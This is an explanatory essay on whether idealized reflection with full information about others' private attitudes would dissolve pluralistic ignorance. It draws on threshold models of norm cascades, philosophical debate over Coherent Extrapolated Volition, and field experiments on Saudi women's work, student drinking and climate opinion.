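# Would full information about others' private attitudes dissolve pluralistic ignorance in idealized reflection?

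## What are pluralistic ignorance and idealized reflection?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. Social psychologists use the idea to explain how a group can maintain a rule that most of its members would like to drop. Idealized reflection, a notion from moral philosophy, is the hypothetical process in which a person revises their values with full information, clear reasoning and enough time. Several philosophers have held that what is good for a person, or even what is right, depends on what that person would want after this process.

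Both ideas bear on sudden moral change. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to approve of those who do. Some norms have looked secure for generations and then collapsed within a few years. One explanation is that many people had rejected them all along and only later learned how many others had too. If so, the decisive information was about other people's attitudes, and a fully informed person would have had it from the start. People reflecting separately under ideal conditions might then arrive at the same change without anyone having to speak up first.

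### A group that is wrong about itself

The term "pluralistic ignorance" dates from a 1931 book by Floyd Allport, an American social psychologist, and his student Daniel Katz, who had surveyed students at Syracuse University. Miller (2023) recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that most white fraternity members said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but most also consistently voted to keep such students out. The tolerant students were the majority, but their other answers showed that they thought they were the minority. Fear of a hostile majority could therefore explain their votes, even though no such majority existed.

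Some of these students may have presented themselves as more tolerant than they were, knowing that someone would read their answers. Any study of private attitudes faces this problem, because a private attitude is what a person thinks of a norm when nobody else will learn of it. Researchers can only approximate that attitude, usually by promising anonymity.

Allport had described the same error in 1924 and called it an "illusion of universality of opinions". He traced it to people's need to know what those around them usually feel and do, which they have to work out from limited evidence. A fraternity member could see how the vote went, but not what the other members thought as they voted.

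On Miller's account, pluralistic ignorance belongs to a group, not to one person who misreads his friends, because the individual errors have to run in the same direction. That separates it from the false consensus effect, the tendency to suppose that other people are more like oneself than they are. Suppose that 60 members of a group of 100 reject a norm. Those 60 guess, on average, that 35 members reject it, and the other 40 guess 25. The 60 who reject it guess higher, so there is some false consensus, but the average guess across the whole group is 31, and the pluralistic ignorance is the gap of 29 between that guess and the true figure. Pluralistic ignorance also differs from simply not knowing, because the members are confident of their wrong answer and so have little reason to ask.

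The error need not favour tradition. In a 1972 study of Vassar College that Miller cites, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were also the most vocal. Prison guards and prisoners have each overestimated their own group's hostility to the other. Correcting these misperceptions can therefore weaken support for a kind norm as well as a cruel one, so the change is not guaranteed to be an improvement.

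### Saying what one does not think

Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads people to publicly express views they do not privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and built a theory on it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), where his cases include the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, restate his model, in which a person has three kinds of utility (ways to gain or lose).

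Anna, a hypothetical member of a 200-person dining society, dislikes its rule of formal dress. Intrinsic utility is what she would gain from getting her way on the rule, in this case a comfortable evening, regardless of how that came about or what anyone knew of her opinion. Reputational utility is what she gains or loses from how other members respond to the opinion she voices. Expressive utility is what she gains by voicing her true opinion, because she prefers to be sincere.

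Only reputation and sincerity affect what Anna says aloud. Her one voice among 200 is unlikely to decide whether the rule survives, so what she says has little effect on whether she gets her comfortable evening, and Kuran sets intrinsic utility aside in his account of how norms change. If E is what she gains by speaking honestly and R is the standing she expects to lose by it, Anna falsely praises the rule whenever R is greater than E.

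People differ in both quantities. Those who care unusually strongly about sincerity speak first, and each of them lowers R for the rest. The rest have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must speak before they will. A run of such steps is a norm cascade, a rapid change in which each person's open departure from a norm makes the next person's more likely. Ross and Wang describe a tipping point after which reputation and sincerity both favor departing from the norm, and praising the old rule damages a person's reputation.

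R is an expectation based on what Anna believes the other members would do to her. That belief depends partly on what she thinks their views are, so if she is mistaken about their views, R can be mistaken too.

Kuran infers hidden dissent largely from how quickly support disappears. The inference is reasonable, but speed alone cannot prove that dissent was hidden, because people sometimes change their minds quickly and sincerely.

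### How the two come apart

Pluralistic ignorance is a false belief about others, while preference falsification is a gap between what a person says and what that person thinks. Because the two often occur together, writers tend to conflate them. Ross and Wang object to a 2016 review by the psychologists Tankard and Paluck, who define pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm while privately rejecting it. That definition describes a conflict within a person and leaves out what the person believes about everybody else.

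The dining society can have preference falsification without pluralistic ignorance, or the reverse. Suppose that 160 of the 200 members dislike formal dress, and everyone knows this because the society posted the result of a secret ballot. But the landlord of their hall likes formal dress and will throw out anyone who complains, so all 160 go on praising the rule. They are falsifying their preferences, although no member is mistaken about how many others dislike the rule.

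In another version of the example, there is no landlord or ballot. The members live far apart, rarely talk, and learn about one another's opinions only from a newsletter, which prints letters every month from the same two enthusiasts for formal dress. Any of the 160 members would answer honestly if asked, but nobody asks, so each assumes that the others agree with the enthusiasts. They wear evening dress because the rule requires it, and following the rule doesn't amount to claiming to like it. The whole society is therefore mistaken about its members' opinions, even though no one has said anything false.

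Disclosure means giving people accurate information about what others privately think. It could greatly help the society with the newsletter, but it would do nothing for the society with the landlord, whose members already have that information and still fear him.

Ross and Wang give real cases of ignorance without falsification. Many college students believe that other students drink more heavily than they do. Rural Chinese women who had thought of divorce as rare and exotic moved to cities, found that it was common, and began to consider leaving unhappy marriages. Neither group had been hiding its views. Ross and Wang expect that a norm can collapse suddenly when people have been hiding their views, but that change tends to come slowly when people are only mistaken about what is normal, as better statistics reach them or they meet different people.

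Ross and Wang use the term more narrowly than Miller, reading the 1931 concept as concerning false beliefs about how others behave. Miller also includes false beliefs about others' attitudes and feelings, and the fraternity survey, as he reports it, fits this wider sense. A question about moral change needs the wider sense too, because people are supposed to have discovered that others disapproved of the norm, not just that others broke it.

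Ross and Wang raise a further doubt, harder to put aside, about calling these attitudes "private". They argue that a purely private preference is an idealization that makes models tractable. In life, people voice their unpopular opinions to people close to them or in like-minded groups, and often form those opinions there. And a student who drinks along with the crowd may have no settled view on whether people ought to drink like that. If so, there is no hidden attitude to disclose. The simple picture, in which each person has a definite view of the norm and the only problem is that others cannot see it, will fit some cases much better than others.

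### Wanting under better conditions

Full-information accounts of value define what is good for a person, or what is worth wanting, by what people would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed one to want. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

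Accounts of idealized reflection differ in detail, but the procedure is much the same. It starts with people as they are, improves what they know or how well they imagine it, and identifies what they would then want. Facts about other people are part of what there is to know. Whether other people should also take part in the reflection, by arguing and setting examples, is a separate question.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explicitly uses idealized reflection in a proposal for what a vastly powerful AI system should do. Yudkowsky argues that the system should serve what humankind would want under improved conditions, which may be far from what people now request. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in an ordinary sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. Extrapolating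 it means working out what Fred would choose if he were better placed to choose.

For humankind as a whole, the relevant wish is the one we would have if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The system would act where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong and clear preference among 10 percent of people might offset a weak and muddled one among 60 percent.

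The example of Fred's diamond explains the clause "knew more." Fred lacks a fact about a box, but the clause also covers facts about other people's attitudes. If a member of a society learned that 160 members dislike formal dress, she might predictably want something different from what she wants now. Yudkowsky also has larger corrections in mind. He wants the extrapolation to run far enough that people recoil from a practice they had thought normal, and he reminds readers how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus.

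The phrase "had grown up farther together" concerns social interaction. Yudkowsky says that a model of humankind's volition should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Dealing with other people is a predictable part of anyone's life, so an extrapolation without it is less accurate. He also wants to capture the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", memes being ideas that pass from one person to another. He allows that the process might leave out some influences, such as the pull of trashy television. He concedes that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, but replies that individual volition is no easier. Where the prediction gives many possible results, the process should measure that uncertainty, which he calls spread.

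Yudkowsky's remark about the padded cell is easy to confuse with his refusal to begin with a system that grants each individual their own extrapolated wish. He worries that such a system could never revise the rules by which individual wishes affect one another, while a collective system could later decide to become an individual one. That argument is about who gets to decide, whereas the padded cell remark bears on pluralistic ignorance because it is about how to find out what anybody would decide.

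A later summary of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in the online reference work Arbital, has no social clause. It lists three conditions: that we knew everything the AI knew, that we could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and that we knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control. Someone who knew only this version could reasonably suppose that one could idealize each person separately.

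Two papers from 2026 borrow from the proposal but do not adopt it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) treat it as a historical precursor and do not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) also move from present preferences to idealized ones, but object that the proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They would instead hold AI systems to fixed minimum standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness.

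Isolated extrapolation works out each person's idealized values separately, without modelling how people would influence one another. Joint extrapolation models people as they interact and change together. The 2004 text clearly calls for the joint kind, but its reasons are general and don't address cases where people influence others only by making a fact known. Isolated extrapolation leaves out interaction with other people, but it can still include accurate information about them. Anna learns the same number from a posted ballot whether she reads it in a crowd or alone. If a moral change came from people discovering one another's views, could separately idealized people arrive at it?

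## Why might full information be thought to do the work of a cascade?

Someone who breaks a norm in public shows everyone watching that at least one member of the group opposed it. When enough people have done so, the rest know roughly what the group thinks of the norm. If that knowledge is all they get from a norm cascade, anyone who already has it doesn't need the cascade. The strongest form of the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

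1. The old norm survives because people misjudge one another. Most members privately reject it, and each of them goes along with it in the belief that most of the others accept it.
2. Idealization supplies the truth about everyone's private attitudes.
3. A person who has this truth loses the reason to falsify her own preference.
4. So each person, idealized separately, ends up where the cascade would have left her, openly against the norm.

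Premise 1 is plausible for some norms, though it isn't true of all of them. *Collective Errors and Errors about the Collective* lists the survival of unpopular norms among the effects of pluralistic ignorance, which it traces to shared misconceptions about which motives are strongest. Premise 2 follows almost directly from what full information means.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Anna praises her dining society's dress rule because she expects to lose more by criticizing it than honesty is worth to her. Suppose that she would lose one unit of standing for each member who sincerely likes the rule, and that speaking honestly is worth 60 units to her. She believes that 180 of the 200 members like the rule, so she expects to lose 180 units and keeps praising it. The true number is 40. Once she knows that, she expects to lose 40 units and gain 60, so she speaks honestly, even though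 her taste in clothes and her courage are the same as before.

This sum leaves out members who dislike the rule but would turn on a critic anyway, perhaps to protect themselves. It also assumes that how risky it is to speak depends on what the other members think, which was not true for the diners who feared their landlord. Whole cultures may differ in the same way. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) conclude from a mathematical model that accurate information works best in "loose" cultures, where norms are flexible, whereas in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict, making it safer to speak up can start a change.

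### How a cascade runs or stalls

If the argument works, it removes the need to predict cascades, which is hard even for someone who knows nearly everything about the people in them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a model of a crowd that may or may not riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. A bigger riot makes each rioter less likely to be arrested, and the threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

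Imagine 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. As Granovetter remarks, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

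If n people are acting now, the number acting at the next step is the number of people whose thresholds are n or lower. In the original crowd this number rises by one at each step, from 1 to 100, but in the altered crowd it is 1 and then 1 again. When the number repeats, the process has reached an equilibrium and stops.

Smoother crowds can behave in the same way as the crowd with a gap at 1, which may look contrived. Granovetter also took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As it increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically but found no obvious sociological reason for it. In another calculation he drew crowds of 100 at random from a large city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is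 equally common. More than half of these crowds produce either no rioters or one, because they happen to lack a person with the lowest threshold or the next lowest.

Friendships also affect who joins. A man who will join once half the crowd is rioting would normally stay out if 48 of 100 people were. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and he gives each friend the weight of two strangers, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. When Granovetter and his co-workers added such friendships to simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result under most of the settings they tried was a single rioter.

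Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the model's outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds. In the stalled crowd, for example, one of the two people with threshold 2 might act a step early on a whim, and everybody else would then follow in turn.

The first person to speak is especially important in these processes. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, model groups of 20 in which everyone starts out silent, as in a classroom after a difficult lecture, and takes the silence to be the norm. Members then take turns, either showing their real inclination or imitating the group. Once one person has spoken, an imitator has about a 74 percent chance of copying the speaker instead of the silent majority if the model's setting for the influence of a small minority is 0.9, and about a 22 percent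 chance if it is 0.5. If members imitate too often, hardly anyone shows an inclination to speak, and the whole population settles into silence.

To extrapolate a society through a cascade, we would need to know people's exact thresholds, their friendships, and how much influence the first person to speak out has, none of which we would need if we could simply tell each person what the others privately think.

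### Agreement and company

Disclosure is at its best in a second group of 100 people, where 80 privately reject a norm but each of the 80 believes that only 10 people do. Each will speak against the norm if they think at least 30 people reject it, so all 80 keep quiet. Once someone tells them the true figure, all 80 are ready to speak at once, and nobody has to go first.

The result is also robust. Raising one person's threshold from 30 to 31 changes nothing, though a change of that size stopped Granovetter's riot. All 80 people would still speak under any mixture of thresholds up to 80. The information can also be fairly inaccurate, since a survey that found only 45 of the 80 dissenters would still move everyone whose threshold is 30. We can predict the outcome by counting the dissenters whose thresholds are no higher than the figure they hear. We only need to count once, because one person's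 speaking does not change how many people privately agree.

The difference lies in the kind of threshold. The 80 people respond to how many others they believe agree with them, while the people in the square respond to how many others they can see acting. Suppose the 80 were like the crowd in the square, and each would speak only after 30 others had spoken. Nobody would start, because nobody has a threshold of 0. Telling them that 80 people agree would not change this unless each had some reason to expect the others to speak first. For such a group, both silence and open dissent can be stable.

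In a real cascade, a neighbor who speaks out provides both evidence about what people think and company for the next person who speaks. Full information replaces the evidence but doesn't by itself provide the company. So premise 3 is most plausible where people keep quiet because they think their views are unusual, and least plausible where they want others beside them before they take a risk.

The stalled crowd is a poor example of pluralistic ignorance for a related reason. Granovetter assumes that people have complete information about what the others are doing, so nobody in the altered crowd has misjudged the riot, and there are no errors to correct. The two people with threshold 2 each correctly see one rioter.

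He does discuss pluralistic ignorance as a complication. Some people may adopt family planning secretly because they expect to suffer if others know they are among the few who have. There may then be enough adopters to meet many of their neighbors' thresholds, but the neighbors don't act because they don't know this. Disclosure would work here even though the thresholds concern action, but people would have to learn what others were doing, not just what they thought.

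### Reading attitudes directly

A shorter version of the argument drops premises 1 and 3. Suppose whoever carries out the extrapolation can read private attitudes directly, without relying on what people say in public. Falsification then can't mislead the extrapolator. In the second group, the extrapolator counts 80 people against the norm and 20 for it while all 100 still follow it. The method works equally well for the diners who feared their landlord, because a direct reading doesn't require anyone to take a risk.

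Granovetter's account of crowds gives this version some support. He cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or even much want to. None could admit this without losing status, so each joined in when the others did. An observer who recorded only what the boys did, or only their thresholds for joining, would not learn that most of them disapproved. Granovetter therefore calls the threshold "purely behavioral", meaning that it does not show what a person thinks is right. He also suggests that the members of a lynch mob may have the same dispositions before, during and after the lynching, although their behavior changes completely. If a norm cascade is like that, private attitudes are the same at the end as at the start, and someone who could read them at the start would not have to wait for the cascade to reveal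 them.

But a direct reading only corrects the record of what people think, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 12 of the 20 people who accept the norm do so because everyone around them seems to, and would drop it if they learned that 80 people reject it. A direct reading would still count 80 people against the norm, but if all 100 people learned that figure, the count would rise to 92. The 12 sincerely accept the norm, so even perfect detection of falsification would not find them.

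In an election, counting the secret ballots is a way of reading private attitudes, and announcing the result is a separate step that discloses them. Ross and Wang describe Donald Trump's first victory in an American presidential election in these terms. Voters who trusted the secrecy of the ballot could express views that they would have concealed under their own names, and the result then showed them that nativist and anti-feminist opinions were more common than people had supposed. Many began to voice them openly. The count would not have had that effect if officials had kept it secret. The example also complicates premise 3, because on Ross and Wang's account these voters learned more than how common their opinions were. They could now also expect the president, his party and friendly media to protect them.

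The shorter version therefore works best when nobody's values change. If a sudden moral change consists entirely of people ceasing to hide their views, reading those views directly captures all of it. But if some people also change their minds, a reading taken beforehand records their old values. An accurate record of what people think today would include the recoil from familiar practices that Yudkowsky hoped for only if people already feel it.

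### Whether better reasoning would be enough

Idealized reflection is supposed to improve people's reasoning as well as their information. Better reasoning alone might be enough to dissolve pluralistic ignorance, since a person who is hiding her own view might work out, without being told, that others are probably hiding theirs.

Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014) argue in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance* that perfectly rational people can be pluralistically ignorant. Under their strict definition, a group is pluralistically ignorant when all its members share a belief, act against it, and take one another's actions as strong evidence that everyone else believes the opposite. In a standard example, no student in a class has understood a difficult lecture, but each keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid and takes the others' silence to mean that they understood.

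Such a student has evidence from observation, which is that nobody is asking questions, and from introspection, which is that she is silent and confused herself, so a silent student can be a confused one. Bjerring and his co-authors hold that in most cases the observation rightly outweighs the introspection. At a party where all the new students are drinking heavily, one who dislikes it sees no sign that the others dislike it too, and may reasonably conclude that they are enjoying themselves. Bjerring and his co-authors make an exception for the people who praise the emperor's new clothes in Hans Christian Andersen's story, because everyone can see that the emperor is naked and has reason to think the others can see it too.

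Grosz (2018), in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, replies that these two kinds of evidence should not be weighed against each other, because one can destroy the value of the other. Suppose a shopper sees a table that looks red and believes that it is red. A sales clerk then mentions that a red light is shining on it. The table's looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red, even though the clerk has given the shopper no opposing evidence that it is some other color.

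Grosz applies this to a dictator with 30 advisors, who sometimes has advisors killed for disagreeing with him. One advisor praises his new policy even though she thinks it is unsound. When she hears the others praise it, she concludes that they mean it. Her conclusion is unjustified, since she knows that any of them would praise the policy whether or not they liked it, for the same reason she did. The class is a milder case. A confused student can't be sure that confused classmates would keep quiet, because some people will put up with embarrassment to learn. But she can't dismiss the possibility, and Grosz thinks this is enough to make her belief irrational.

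Suppose the student begins by giving each classmate an even chance of having understood. Those who understood always stay silent, and those who didn't stay silent half the time. A silent classmate then has a two-thirds chance of having understood. The silence should raise her estimate, as Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen would expect, but if all 30 of her classmates are silent, she should still expect about 10 of them to be as lost as she is. Her evidence falls far short of justifying the belief that all 30 understood. In the advisor's case, supporters and opponents are equally likely to offer praise, so hearing it shouldn't change her estimate. On these assumptions, Grosz has the stronger argument.

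One reply to Grosz comes from psychology. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland found in 1987 and 1991 that people tend to think they are more bashful and more afraid of embarrassment than the average person. Someone who believes this about herself has a reason to attribute her own silence to fear but to take other people's silence as a sign of what they think. Grosz answers that such a person can learn from introspection only how strongly fear affects her, so she has no basis for comparing herself with others. The finding explains why people make this mistake, but it doesn't show that they are right to make it.

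Grosz allows that ignorance can be rational in unusual cases. An instructor might tell the class, with apparent sincerity, that every previous student found the lecture easy, or a therapist might tell each student that she is more fearful than average. In both cases the students have testimony as well as silence and their own feelings. Philip Sink raises a more general doubt in his talk *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022), arguing that the case for irrationality depends on assumptions about introspection. A person has to notice that she is concealing something before she can suspect others of doing the same.

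Suppose, though, that Grosz is right about the standard cases. On his view, the rational response is to suspend judgment about what the others think, which is not the same as finding out that they agree. Suspending judgment might be enough for some people to speak. In the second group of 100, a person who gave each of the other 99 an even chance of rejecting the norm would expect about 50 dissenters, including herself. She might well speak if her threshold were 30. With a threshold of 60 she would stay silent, although she would have spoken if she had known the true figure of 80. Even odds are only one way to represent suspended judgment, and a cautious person might want stronger evidence before risking her reputation. Grosz accepts that a student who suspended judgment might go on hiding her confusion.

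A larger obstacle is that the same evidence can fit more than one situation. All 30 advisors in a cabinet might secretly think the policy unsound, or only one might, while the other 29 sincerely support it. A dissenter would hear the same praise for the policy in both cases and know the same things about her own fear. However well she reasons, she must reach the same conclusion in both, and if that conclusion is definite, it is wrong in one of them. She could learn which case she is in only from new information.

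More of the usual evidence may not supply it, either. *The probability of pluralistic ignorance* (Fernandez-Duque, 2022) models people who act one after another, each trying to conform to what they believe is the majority attitude. Learning can remain incomplete, and people can conform to a view they wrongly believe is the majority's and earn the real majority's disapproval for it.

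## What happens when real people learn what others privately think?

People who cannot work out one another's opinions can still learn them from an anonymous poll if someone announces the result. Economists and psychologists have tried versions of this with opinions about women's work, student drinking, climate change and political protest. They usually tell part of the group the true figure (the treatment group) but not the rest (the control group), so any later difference between the two was probably caused by learning the figure.

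Disclosure might change what people believe about others, how they behave, or what they privately think of the norm. The argument for idealization requires that the change in beliefs about others lead to a change in behavior. It works best if private attitudes stay the same, because measurements taken before disclosure would then still be accurate. But a change in behavior doesn't show that anyone's private attitude has changed, and these experiments seldom asked people for their own opinion again after disclosure.

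### Saudi husbands and women's work

The best evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35, who came to a hotel in Riyadh in sessions of about 30. The men in each session were from the same part of the city, and the average man knew about half of the others in the room. Each man said anonymously whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. While 87 percent of the men agreed, the average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men underestimated the agreement in their own session.

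A randomly chosen half of the men then saw a chart of the real answers from their session. All 500 chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men and got usable answers from 381. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect.

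| What the researchers measured | Control group | Men who saw the chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service (same day) | 23.5% | 32.0% | 0.03 |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% | 0.001 |
| Wife interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.01 |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% | 0.47 |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% | 0.02 |
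| Average guess of neighbors' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% | below 0.001 |

The last row covers beliefs about others, and the rest cover behavior, although the question about driving lessons was hypothetical. The table doesn't cover the men's own opinions, because the researchers did not ask for them again. They think few of the men changed their minds, since most already supported women working.

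The results for the 65 men who had opposed it are harder to interpret. About 11 percent of the opponents in the control group signed their wives up, and the chart seems to have raised that figure by 11 points, but with so few men the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. As Bursztyn and colleagues note, the chart may have persuaded some of these men. Others may have kept their opinion and changed only their behavior, because they care about their reputation and had been badly wrong about the group. On average, opponents had guessed that 13 of the other 29 men were supporters, while supporters had guessed nearly 19. If the chart did persuade them, an earlier measure of their private attitudes would be out of date.

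As the argument implies, the men who responded to the chart were mostly those who had not overestimated support. Their sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent. Among men who had overestimated support, sign-ups fell from 31 to 28 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. However, the difference in the chart's effect between the two groups is uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.12.

Some men may have given the answer they thought a researcher would like, as may the fraternity members of 1931. Bursztyn and his co-authors checked for this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men, in which 82 percent supported women's work and 92 percent underestimated that support. They used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. One group sees a list of contentious statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Another group does the same with a list that adds the statement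 about women's work. If the average count were 2.0 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, about 80 percent of people would agree with the added statement. The real list experiment also gave 80 percent, so politeness can't account for much of the support.

The researchers also worked with a Saudi company that was hiring interviewers for a day. About 300 women could choose between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. The company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 percent of young married men in the national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18 to about 33 percent. The share who turned up for it rose from 15 to about 26 percent, according to the company's records, which are better evidence than what husbands say on the telephone. The result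 shows that people act on news of what others will accept. It doesn't show a group correcting a mistake about itself, because these women learned about men's opinions.

Misjudging others' opinions was only one obstacle in Riyadh. Even among the men who had seen the chart, about two-thirds took the $5 gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a new job, and many already had a job they did at home. Anna, by contrast, had only her reputation and her wish to be honest to consider, so correcting one belief was enough to change what she did.

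The survey question was also very broad. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely reproduced the underestimation on the questions taken from the earlier study, but the pattern was markedly different on three further questions about how women's employment affects the family. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still believe that a mother's job is bad for her children. If he does, his neighbors learn only part of what he thinks from the figure of 87 percent.

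### Drinking at Princeton

Schroeder and Prentice found that students' behavior changed without the change in beliefs that should have caused it. Their paper, *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), starts from surveys in which students thought their peers were more relaxed about drinking than they themselves were. In one such survey, by Perkins and Berkowitz in 1986, fewer than 20 percent of students chose either of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, but more than 60 percent chose one of them as the general view on campus.

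At Princeton, 452 students attended a one-hour session at the start of their first semester. They all watched a short video of students in situations involving alcohol and then talked about drinking for 20 minutes. In some sessions, the student leader explained pluralistic ignorance, reported that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and asked the group how this could have happened. In the other sessions, students discussed making responsible personal decisions.

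Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered another questionnaire. Those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported about 3.1 drinks a week, compared with about 5.1 among those who had discussed personal decisions. About one in five students in each group did not drink at all, so the difference came from drinkers who drank less.

The students also rated their own comfort with campus drinking, and that of the average student, on a scale from 1 to 11. Their own comfort hardly changed over the period, going from 6.98 to 7.06. Their rating of the average student fell from 7.76 to 7.31, which narrowed the gap between self and others from 0.78 to 0.25. But the gap narrowed about as much after one kind of discussion as after the other. By the follow-up, the lesson on pluralistic ignorance had no visible effect on students' own attitudes or on their beliefs about the average student.

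Schroeder and Prentice explain the result by separating what a norm prescribes from how strongly people feel bound by it. They had measured each student's fear of disapproval. Among students who had discussed personal decisions, the fearful ones drank more than average, whatever they thought of their peers. The less fearful ones drank less if they thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking than they were. Among students who had learned about pluralistic ignorance, the fearful ones followed the same pattern as everyone else. Schroeder and Prentice conclude that these students felt less pressure to conform because they knew that support for heavy drinking was not unanimous. On this account, a person can stop fearing the group without estimating its average opinion more accurately. That would help the argument for idealization, because it doesn't matter why Anna comes to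 expect less harm from speaking, as long as she does.

The experiment is weaker than the Saudi one. It had no untreated group, because university officials objected to leaving any students without a discussion. As Schroeder and Prentice admit, the data alone therefore can't rule out that talking about personal decisions made students more anxious about drinking. The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to one discussion or the other, but tested the result as if each student were independent. Students who live together affect one another's drinking, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.05 implies. The sample was smaller than planned because the researchers had to stop collecting answers after the student newspaper ran an article about the project.

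Many later campus programs tell students how much their peers drink rather than what their peers privately think of drinking. Such a program can reduce drinking by showing heavy drinkers that they are unusual, even if nobody on campus has been hiding disapproval. Its success would therefore be little evidence of what happens when people learn one another's private attitudes.

### Climate opinion in 11 countries

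A much larger experiment found that accurate information changed very little. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries in the autumn of 2022. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens think human activity is at least partly responsible for climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil, where 88 percent held this view and the average guess was about 67 percent.

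Some of this gap may come from how people estimate percentages in general. People tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones on any subject, so even someone with no particular idea about climate opinion would probably guess below 88 percent. In China, participants underestimated the share who think humans are partly responsible by 29 points and overestimated the share who think humans are mainly responsible by 17 points. This pattern doesn't look like the result of a few loud skeptics misleading the public.

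Half of the participants then read the true figure for their country, which came from a 2020 poll, and the other half read only a reminder of their own guess. Geiger and colleagues looked for effects among those who accept that humans contribute to climate change:

- **Beliefs about others:** The figure raised people's estimates of how many fellow citizens would change their way of life, or would want government action to be a high priority, by about 1.5 points each. Neither increase was clearly more than chance.
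- **Willingness to speak:** People became slightly more willing to give their opinion on climate change to strangers, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The plausible range for this effect includes zero.
- **Own attitudes:** People's own willingness to change their way of life did not move, and neither did the priority they gave to government action. In both cases the data were more than 200 times as likely if the figure had no effect as if it had one.

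A true figure about other people left participants' attitudes and intended behavior almost unchanged, which seems to count against the argument. But the disclosure was a poor match for what the researchers measured. Someone in São Paulo can learn that 88 percent of Brazilians accept a fact about the climate without learning whether any of them would approve of giving up their cars. Disclosure should also do little where few people are hiding their views, and participants were already fairly willing to speak, with averages of about 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

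Geiger and her co-authors suggest another reason why earlier studies had looked more promising, which is that many of them used invented figures, and an invented consensus can be more impressive than the real one. They also cite a recent experiment in 63 countries, in which a message about public agreement on the climate emergency likewise failed to change people's willingness to act.

Information about what others would do might have more effect, because people misjudge this more. Geiger and her co-authors reanalyzed surveys from 55 countries that had asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others would. On average, people underestimated the share of their compatriots who would give by 28 percentage points, ranging from 11 in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Geiger and her co-authors suggest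 that correcting such errors might work better in tight cultures than in loose ones, the reverse of what Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand concluded from their model. They could not test this because their experiment covered only 11 countries.

### Staying home because others will go

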